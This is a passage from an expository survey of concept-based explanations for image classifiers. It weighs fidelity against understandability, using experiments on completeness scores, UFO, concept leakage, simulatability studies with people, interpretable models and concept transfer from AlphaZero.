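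Completeness uses accuracy on the correct labels, so it can differ from fidelity. With two classes, if the network and its explanation are each right on 80% of images but make their mistakes on different ones, completeness is 1 even though they agree on only 60%. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) applies the score's main term to the network's own answers. With one yes-or-no concept and two possible answers, the term equals the share of the network's answers that you would predict correctly by guessing the more common answer when the concept is present and the more common answer when it is absent. For the lamp, this share is the same 93%.

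The small network that rebuilds the embedding also makes a good completeness score weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Kumar and Ahuja tested completeness-style scoring on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs into 101 object categories. One explanation copied the weights of the network's final layer, so it was perfect by construction. Another used random directions and random importances. With the usual training method, the copied weights recovered the network's chosen class for only 9.0% of images, while the random explanation recovered it for 97.6%, even though its class scores were far off.

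Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, has no trained parts. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance in the explanation and adds the results. One of its error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities and the explanation's. If the network gives "bedroom" 0.7 and "hotel room" 0.3, and the explanation gives each 0.5, the error is 0.2.

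Seven methods that find concepts automatically were tested with SURF, using five concepts per class. Five of the methods picked the same class as the network for more than 90% of images, but their probability errors were large. The best was a sparse autoencoder, with an error of 0.195. The matrix factorisation method CRAFT picked the network's class 90.6% of the time, but its error was 0.878, about the same as that of random explanations.

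This is a strict test, and some of the error may come from scale. If an explanation's importances are too small, its probabilities will be almost equal, even if it ranks the right class first. CRAFT estimates importances from how sensitive the output is to each concept, and these importances don't have to add up to the class scores. The results are good evidence that readers can't calculate the network's output from the numbers they see, but weaker evidence that the concepts lack the information needed to predict it.

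### How UFO trades one goal against the other

These methods differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell from comparing them how much fidelity is lost by making explanations more understandable. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues put the methods into a single framework and varied fidelity and understandability separately.

An explanation in UFO consists of two maps. The first turns the embedding h into concept scores, and the second turns those scores into a prediction of the network's output:

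embedding → concept scores → predicted output

In the experiments, both maps are linear. Each concept score is a weighted sum of neurons, and each predicted class score is a weighted sum of concept scores. Training minimises

λ₁ × (difference from the network's output) + λ₂ × (difference from people's concept labels)

The first term favours explanations that imitate the network. The second favours a high "bed" score when people have labelled a bed. Another penalty gradually forces the weights of all but K concepts to zero.

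Ramaswamy and colleagues define three grades of understandability by how the explanation presents each concept:

- Most understandable: a yes or no, taken from people's labels.
- Somewhat understandable: a probability, such as a 74% chance that there is a bed.
- Least understandable: a raw score, which can be any number.

They also define grades of fidelity. The strictest requires the explanation to match the network's output for every possible image. They couldn't optimise for this in practice. The next requires it to match all the class scores on the labelled images, and the loosest requires it to match only the predicted class.

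The grades of understandability are assumptions about people, since nobody tested these explanations on readers. Replacing yes-or-no labels with probabilities also changes the source of the concepts from human labels to the network's activations. If the network fails to detect a bed in a dark photograph, the human label is still "yes" but the probability may be low. The experiment therefore can't separate how much predictive accuracy is lost by using yes-or-no values from how much is lost by using human labels.

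### Testing the trade-off

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained three versions of the ResNet-18 scene classifier's output: indoor or outdoor, 16 groups of scenes such as "home/hotel", and the 20 individual scene classes most common in ADE20k. They started with 309 concepts and removed those that correlated strongly with others. They used 16 concepts for the indoor/outdoor version and 32 for the others, and tested the explanations on 3,947 images that they hadn't used for training.

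The table shows the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's, for the first two versions. Lower is better.

| Concepts given as | Indoor/outdoor, all scores | Indoor/outdoor, predicted class | 16 groups, all scores | 16 groups, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| raw scores | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

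Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that fidelity falls as understandability rises. Of the four columns, only the one for 16 groups with all scores matched follows that order throughout. For indoor/outdoor scenes with all scores matched, raw scores did best, but probabilities did worse than yes-or-no labels. When the explanation had to match only the predicted class, probabilities did best in both versions, and raw scores did worst for indoor/outdoor.

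The comparison between raw scores and yes-or-no labels is more consistent. When the explanation had to match all the scores, raw scores did better than labels in all three versions, including the one with 20 scene classes (2.20 against 4.12).

The columns for the predicted class are hard to interpret. Two lists of probabilities can be at most about 1.41 apart by this measure, so the distances must be between class scores that aren't probabilities. Training an explanation only to pick the right class doesn't make it match the size of those scores. Doubling all of the explanation's scores would leave its chosen class unchanged but could greatly increase the distance. A large number in these columns therefore doesn't mean the explanation often picks the wrong class.

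The 6.79 is also odd because training on all the scores directly reduces the distance in the table, yet the explanation trained only on the predicted class came closer, at 5.00. Unsuccessful training or a poor choice of concepts could explain this, so the 6.79 probably shouldn't be read as the effect of using probabilities.

Raw scores should also do well because each class score is itself a weighted sum of neurons. Two raw numbers can therefore represent both indoor/outdoor scores exactly, and the explanation had 16. With 32 concepts, it also had more than enough for 16 groups or 20 classes. Only the requirement to match people's labels stops the explanation from copying the final layer, and Ramaswamy and colleagues chose whichever strength of that requirement best explained the network. It could be as low as 0.005 times the weight on imitating the output. The low distance of 0.93 is therefore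 poor evidence that the named concepts themselves predict the network's output well.

The experiment shows that yes-or-no labels for a few concepts miss much of what determines the scores, as one would expect, but it doesn't establish a general trade-off. In AlexNet, principal components explained the layer better than neurons did and also made more sense to people, so improving one property doesn't always worsen the other.

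### Six explanations of a bedroom

The choice of goals also changed which concepts appeared in the explanation. The table lists the three concepts with the largest weights, positive or negative, for "bedroom".

| Concepts given as | Matching all scores | Matching the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| probabilities | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
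| raw scores | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

Only one of the six lists contains "bed". In that list, "building" has a negative weight, which makes sense because photographs of buildings are usually taken outdoors. It's much harder to see why a footbridge or a cap is among the three most important concepts for a bedroom.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each class between pairs of explanations. The median overlap was one concept when the classes were individual scenes or groups of scenes, and two when they were indoor and outdoor. Two top-ten lists drawn from the same 16 concepts would have to share at least four, so the indoor/outdoor explanations must have drawn on largely different sets of concepts.

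Some of the disagreement comes from the method, which removed correlated concepts separately for each grade of understandability. But this can't explain the difference between "bed, building, pillow" and "cap, buffet, saucepan", because both are from the yes-or-no grade. A more likely reason is that many combinations of concepts predict the network's output about equally well, so a small change in the goal can change which combination is chosen.

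Explanations with yes-or-no labels also tended to use larger, more common and easier-to-detect concepts than explanations with raw scores. A yes-or-no label for a rare object carries little information because it is "no" for nearly every photograph, while a raw score for the same object still varies from one photograph to the next.

Whether a method allows negative weights also affects which concepts it chooses. IBD doesn't allow them, so it has to choose concepts that count towards the class. Its main concepts for "bedroom" included headboard, pillow and eiderdown, while the closest version of UFO chose grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe. IBD's explanation is much easier to read, but it leaves out anything that counts against "bedroom".

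### What else a concept score contains

Suppose the raw score for "bed" is 5.0 in bedrooms and 5.3 in hotel rooms with beds. As probabilities, these are 99.3% and 99.5%, so a reader would conclude that both rooms have a bed. But a rule with a threshold of 5.15 could tell the two kinds of room apart. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information that isn't part of the concept.

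In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained one network to score each image for "is a 4" and "is a 5", and another to tell from these two scores whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

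The scores worked because they show how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a score that means "no" contains information about the digit. The first network had learned its concepts without being trained on the odd-or-even task, so leakage doesn't require training the two parts together.

Concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, and training them together with the final prediction can make this worse. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the concept model was given labels for only two. A network given the true labels of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The concept model reached 0.999 using two scores with the same names, so those scores must have carried information about the missing concept.

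*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that, because of leakage, it is wrong to read a score of 0.74 as a 74% chance that there is a bed. With leakage, part of an explanation's fidelity can also come from information the reader doesn't know about. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities and raw scores in UFO may include other information, possibly even about concepts with no label. This could account for some of the gap between 0.93 and 4.20. But a raw score might also reflect how large or visible the bed is, which a reader could understand, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

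Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true label c and learned score ĉ, and a task with answer y, they calculate

leakage = (information in ĉ about y − information in c about y) / total uncertainty in y

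and count negative results as zero. If knowing whether there is a bed removes 30% of the uncertainty about the scene, but knowing the "bed" score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2. A companion measure captures how much more the scores reveal about one another than the true labels do. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a similar comparison, training one classifier on the true labels and another on the learned scores to see how much better the second one does.

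Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two versions of a concept model on computer-drawn shapes, one with ten times as much weight on learning the concepts as the other. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the learned scores with the true concept labels, the version with more weight on the concepts did as well as the true labels allow, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Its final stage had learned to use information in the scores that the labels didn't contain.

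One remedy is to convert each score to a yes or no before using it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to impose a real bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in models that used yes-or-no scores and had their two parts trained separately. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no features can capture a lot about simple images, so converting the scores may not remove every problem.

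### Whether leakage is always bad

Removing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the list is usually incomplete and that some leakage is therefore worth having. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in a part that people can change separately.

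He tested this on bird photographs, using only 22 labelled concepts to identify the species. A model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A second model, which used the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers, was right 73.3% of the time. Its training also penalised mistakes it made when given the true concept labels. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts still improved the second model's answers.

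Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, versus 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random starts. He takes this as a strong sign that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way.

The largest weights can be misleading, though. The unlabelled numbers could together affect the answer more than the five main concepts, even if each has a small weight. For example, five weights of 1 add up to 5, but 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The improvement from 47.6% to 73.3% also suggests that the unlabelled numbers matter a great deal.

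Parisini and colleagues found that bad results after correcting concepts are a reliable sign that hidden information is leaking, but good results don't rule leakage out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a more accurate model with a partial explanation is better than a less accurate one with no leakage. That is a reasonable argument for using such a model, as long as readers know the explanation is partial. But the accuracy that comes from the 500 unlabelled numbers shouldn't count as evidence that people understand the model's decisions.

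### How many concepts people can use

Adding named concepts should reduce the need for unlabelled information, but readers have to keep track of them all. In one example from *Overlooked Factors*, a "bedroom" prediction is the sum of 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. Other methods choose from hundreds of concepts, or more than a thousand.

To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon's crowdworking site. Participants saw a photograph and marked which concepts from a list were present. The page used their answers to calculate explanation scores for four scene classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the network would predict. Another group saw ten example photographs of each class instead of concepts.

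| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the concepts people marked gave the network's answer the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which the true labels gave the network's answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have matched the network 100% of the time. People's mistakes in recognising concepts lowered this figure by about 35 points, even with only eight concepts, so an explanation with perfect fidelity can still lead people to the wrong answer.

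The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, partly based on people's preferences. In a separate question, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the one they liked best. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

People had already become worse at finding concepts between 8 and 16 concepts, and the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32, so the experiment doesn't show a sudden drop at 32. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and the researchers point out that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation. The limit is best treated as a rough guide for explanations for the general public.

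Using more concepts doesn't always improve fidelity. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts per class, four of the seven automatic methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, though their gains levelled off.

HU-MCD is a version of MCD designed to be easier to understand, partly by using a model that separates objects from their surroundings. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that, in experiments that included tests with people, HU-MCD made concepts more understandable while keeping the explanations faithful. Kumar and Ahuja's results partly support this. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD had a probability error of 0.384, compared with 0.426 for MCD, but MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD as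 the number of concepts grew. Both methods represent each concept by several directions, so five concepts can contain many more than five numbers.

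## How to weigh understandability against predictive power

Suppose we have two explanations of a network that sorts photographs into bedrooms and hotel rooms. One uses eight named concepts and matches the network's answer on 75% of photographs. The other uses 200 learned features, many of them nameless, and matches it on 95%. The UFO experiments measured gaps of this kind, but no measurement can settle which explanation to prefer. Some researchers would put fidelity first, some would put understandability first, and others try to avoid the choice by building different models, judging features on a practical task, or teaching people to understand more.

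### Fidelity first

The argument for fidelity is that an explanation of a network should be true of that network. The explanation is false wherever it predicts a different answer from the network's. A reader who has only the explanation can't tell where it is false, and is more likely to act on it if it is clear. On this view, researchers should set a minimum level of fidelity and compare the clarity of only the explanations that reach it.

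Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people can't trust an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a decision, show how a false explanation can still persuade. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe experiments in which many of these methods produced nearly the same map after researchers had reset all the network's weights. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked right to people because people notice edges too.

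An explanation can match a network's outputs while relying on features the network doesn't use, so a test of fidelity also has to check which features the network actually uses to produce those outputs. For example, US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that includes race could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never uses race.

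Putting fidelity first has no natural stopping point, because a perfectly faithful explanation would, as Rudin says, be the model itself. A minimum of 90% or 95% avoids that, but the argument for fidelity doesn't determine the number, which depends on what readers will do with the explanation and how much harm their mistakes could do. Rudin's 90% argument is also too strong when the errors are predictable. If an explanation fails only on photographs taken at night, people can still rely on it for the others.

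### Understandability first

The opposite view is that an explanation helps people only as far as they understand it, however accurate it is. Researchers should therefore decide how much their readers can follow, then look for the most faithful explanation within that limit. Rudin cites an old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, which would allow eight concepts but not 200 features.

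In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott explain what could be lost under such a limit. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. An explanation that short leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks are. If a paragraph were enough, they add, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

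They conclude that the field should spend less on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's behaviour from its neurons and circuits. They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks himself has worked on.

Their argument works well against a short account of everything a model does, but less well against a short account of one decision or task. Rudin points out that a model made of logical rules can be large even though its explanation of each decision is small. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, 20 units out of 512 were enough to recognise ski resorts fairly well. Patterns across many neurons also need names that people understand, so starting from them doesn't remove the trade-off.

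### When the less faithful explanation wins

How much clarity is worth can be calculated for the two explanations of the bedroom network. Suppose readers can follow the eight concepts on every photograph, so they predict the network's answer correctly 75% of the time. They can follow the 200 features on only a share p of photographs, where they are right 95% of the time. On the rest they guess, and are right half the time. Their overall accuracy with the 200 features is

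0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.45p

This is higher than 0.75 only if p is more than 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56. Readers who can follow the 200 features on half the photographs would be right 72.5% of the time, so they would do better with the eight concepts.

The threshold depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| none | 0.56 |
| readers can follow the eight concepts on only 80% of photographs | 0.44 |
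| readers who misread the 200 features are right 30% of the time, not 50% | 0.69 |
| the network has 16 possible answers, so guesses are right 1 time in 16 | 0.77 |

It's also easy to overestimate p. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that an average interpretability score can mislead when it gives every feature equal weight. If people can understand 190 of the 200 features, the average looks excellent. But if every photograph strongly activates at least one of the other ten, people may not be able to fully follow the explanation of any photograph.

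Giving people both explanations might be better than choosing one. If they use the 200 features when they can follow them and the eight concepts otherwise, their accuracy is 0.95p + 0.75(1 − p), which is never below 75%. This assumes that the eight concepts work equally well on the harder photographs, and that people notice when they can't follow the 200 features. The second assumption is doubtful, given how confident people were about DINOv2 features they misread.

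### What an average can hide

All these figures are averages, so they count every photograph equally. Rudin mentions a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which refers to the equipment rather than the patient. Suppose this word decides a similar network's answer for 20 out of 1,000 x-rays, and an explanation using eight medical concepts correctly predicts the network's answer for 750 of the 1,000. All 20 dangerous cases could be among the other 250, and predicting them correctly would raise fidelity only from 75% to 77%.

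An explanation that doesn't mention the word is likely to fail in the cases where the word decides the answer. If the explanation's mistakes were random, we would expect them to include only about five of those 20 cases. Even an explanation with 95% fidelity makes 50 mistakes, which could include all 20.

The mistakes are at least a good place to look for the shortcut. If all 20 cases are among them, they make up 8% of the simpler explanation's mistakes and 40% of the more faithful one's, compared with 2% of all the x-rays. A faithful explanation can therefore help even someone who can't read it, because it leaves fewer mistakes to check. But this works only if the explanation misses the shortcut. If one of its 200 features responds to the word "portable", the 20 cases are no longer among its mistakes, and someone has to recognise what that feature means to find the shortcut.

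### Claims that could turn out to be false

Whichever quality researchers put first, they need to say what would show that an explanation has failed. Leavitt and Morcos think interpretability research relies too much on pictures that feel convincing, and ask for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Their first example is the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter.

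The strongest version of these claims predicts how removing parts of the network will affect its accuracy, and experiments could prove those predictions wrong. If selective neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, removing neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective ones should reduce it further. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

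Requiring this at the start of a project could discourage exploration, since researchers often don't know what to predict until they have looked around. Leavitt and Morcos accept this concern and consider intuition an indispensable first step, but they object to stopping there. They also recommend controlled experiments with people whenever a method is meant to help people.

### Asking people to forecast the model

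Simulatability tests measure how well people can use an explanation to predict a model's output. A high score requires the explanation to be both faithful and understandable, because people predict wrongly from a clear but false explanation and have to guess if a faithful one is unreadable. The formula 0.50 + 0.45p is a hypothetical score on such a test.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran these tests with 1,150 people, using six kinds of heatmap that show which parts of an image influenced a network. Each participant went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the network's answers and then forecast its answers for seven new ones. The researchers hid the heatmaps during the forecasts, because a heatmap could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the network works. They defined an explanation's usefulness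 after K training images as

utility = P(correct forecast after training with explanations) / P(correct forecast after training without them)

The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, the network was wrong on half of the images, so recognizing the animal didn't help people predict its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for two of the six methods and for a heatmap that doesn't depend on the network. That heatmap highlights whatever is visually striking in the image.

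| Task | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky or wolf | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 74.0 |
| leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 55.6 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the huskies, where people only had to notice that the network was using the background. SmoothGrad helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues say that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak, because the unrelated heatmap slightly lowered accuracy in two tasks and slightly raised it in the third.

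Their utility score also makes the difference between tasks look larger than it is. People were already right 75.2% of the time on the leaves, so even perfect forecasts would have scored only 1.33, just below the 1.34 that Grad-CAM scored on the huskies. Grad-CAM achieved 54% of the possible improvement on the huskies, compared with 40% for SmoothGrad on the leaves.

The researchers then compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how much the class score falls as they remove the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important. The more faithful methods weren't more useful, and if anything were slightly less so. Six methods are too few to show that faithfulness reduces usefulness, but a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help anyone.

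Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where in an image a network finds the features it uses, but not what it detects there. Knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't help if the foxes' ears are similar and the important difference is their shape. The highlighted regions did look more alike in the tasks where heatmaps helped less. If this is right, named features could succeed where heatmaps failed, but the experiment didn't test any.

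Simulatability has some of the same weaknesses as fidelity. People can predict the network's output correctly from a concept that only correlates with the one it uses, and an average score can hide a shortcut the network rarely uses. Choosing the test images deliberately helps with both problems. For example, to learn whether people think a network uses beds or lamps, researchers can show them bedrooms without lamps and lamps in rooms without beds.

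### Building models that explain themselves

Rudin prefers models that people can read directly to explanations of opaque ones, at least for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, while a readable model is its own explanation. If the readable model is equally accurate, there is no reason to use the opaque one. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict.

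Her best example is a replacement for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The replacement predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models make similar numbers of each kind of error. The replacement is also less prone to data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of the factors wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 factors contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

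Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team find false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

This approach doesn't remove the need to weigh the two goals. Because the model is its own explanation, its fidelity is perfect, but any cost of keeping it simple now falls on its accuracy about the world. One way Rudin builds such models is to minimise

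share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Whoever chooses λ still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model.

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. Her examples mostly use data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, but a single pixel means almost nothing. She says some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy. However, a model that relies only on named concepts can be much less accurate, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment. Building a new interpretable model also doesn't explain a network that people already use.

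Rudin suggests that regulators could ban opaque models for certain decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule suits image networks better because it requires measuring how much accuracy interpretable methods lose, instead of assuming that they lose none.

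### Judging features by what they help people do

Smith and colleagues took a more practical approach to judging dictionaries. They reasoned that a good dictionary should help with a task people already care about, and do at least about as well as simpler methods.

In work published in March 2025, they tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests and tested them on different datasets with new "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They expected a classifier that used only a few dictionary features to perform well on the new datasets, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

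Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations rather than named features, was nearly perfect even on the new data. A single dictionary feature couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team trained them on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the dictionary had lost relevant information. The team lowered the priority of this line of research.

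The dictionary did help in one way, because its features quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Even this advantage may not be unique to dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when looking for accidental correlations and poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once they found a strong method for comparison.

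Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-request task doesn't test whether features are understandable, because nobody had to understand them to run it. He added that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding, for example by reading the features and removing those that shouldn't affect the answer. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that features justified on practical grounds should be useful for practical tasks, and that the size of the gap suggests the dictionary missed the right concepts. He said several other failed applications had also changed his mind.

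Marks is right that we can learn little about understandability from the result, and Nanda is right that it counts against the dictionary as a tool for this task. How much understanding is worth depends on the task. It may add nothing if a classifier only has to raise an alarm, but it could matter a great deal if a person has to decide whether the alarm makes sense. These experiments used language models, so they don't show how dictionaries would compare with probes on photographs.

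### Teaching people unfamiliar concepts

All the calculations so far treat readers' abilities as fixed, but people can learn. If a feature predicts a model's behaviour well but has no name, teaching people to recognise it may be better than replacing it with a familiar but less accurate concept.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess. AlphaZero taught itself the game and plays better than any human. For many positions, the researchers compared the sequence of moves it preferred with weaker alternatives. They looked for a direction v with as little total weight as possible that satisfied

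v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activations along a weaker one. Such a direction represents something that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan.

They then looked for concepts that were both teachable and new. For each concept, they needed a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions that illustrate the concept. This requirement ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the students on some of these positions and tested them on others. They then discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts because the activations from human games could represent them about as well as those from AlphaZero's own games.

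Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn the concepts from examples, without names or descriptions. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
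| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural bishop move. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop first to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defences. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead, but only because that pawn had moved.

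This is also a simulatability test, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. But no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less likely to do this. They present the study as a proof of concept, which seems right for four people with about four puzzles per concept.

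It's unclear how far this would apply to image networks. Few people who receive an explanation have a grandmaster's training or patience, and the researchers tested only a small, carefully chosen fraction of the concepts they found. Even so, lacking a name is a poor reason to discard a feature, because people may be able to learn to use it from examples.

### What the explanation is for

The balance depends on which mistakes an explanation could cause and how easily someone would notice them. For debugging, understandability usually matters more. A developer who suspects that a network relies on snow can edit the snow out of some photographs and see whether the output changes. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses an afternoon, but an explanation that suggests nothing to test could leave the fault in place for months. An explanation used for debugging should also include the images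 whose outputs it predicts wrongly, grouped by anything they have in common, so that the developer can investigate those next.

An auditor has the opposite problem, because reporting a shortcut that doesn't exist leads to more checks, but missing a real one could put a dangerous system into use. Fidelity should therefore come first, particularly for rare groups of images, and the auditor can use features without names as long as they help to find failures. The audit should report fidelity for the worst-predicted group as well as the average, and say how thoroughly the auditor searched the images that the explanation fails on. Suppose an explanation fails on 25,000 out of 100,000 images, and the auditor examines 100 of these at random without finding the shortcut. At the usual 95% confidence level, the shortcut could still be present in up to about 3% of the 25,000, or 750 images, so it would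 be misleading to report only that no shortcut was found.

Someone who wants to know why a system made a decision about them needs an explanation that is short and true of their case. In an example from Rudin, a bank tells an applicant that their loan application would have succeeded with $1,000 less debt. The applicant may spend months paying that off, so a clear but false reason is worse here than admitting that part of the decision has no simple explanation. European law gives people certain rights to an explanation, but Rudin points out that it isn't clear whether the explanation has to be faithful to the model.

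High average fidelity doesn't help this person if the explanation is wrong about their decision. The organisation should test whether changing the stated reason changes the outcome, and say how much of the score the reason accounts for. For an image, it should also show the evidence for the answer the network rejected. Rudin gives an example in which a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so someone who saw only the husky heatmap would think the explanation was much better than it is.

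Early in scientific research, discarding a feature because nobody understands it may be the worse mistake, since that feature could be the discovery. Later, the bigger danger is believing that a pattern in the network is also a fact about the world. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found inside a model is only a hypothesis about the subject it was trained on, and that testing it requires independent evidence, such as new data or experiments. For example, the x-ray network's use of the word "portable" could faithfully explain its predictions without helping us understand disease. Scientists should therefore report how well a feature predicts both the network's answers and the correct answers in new data. They should also publish examples of the predictive features they can't name, so that others can try to identify them.
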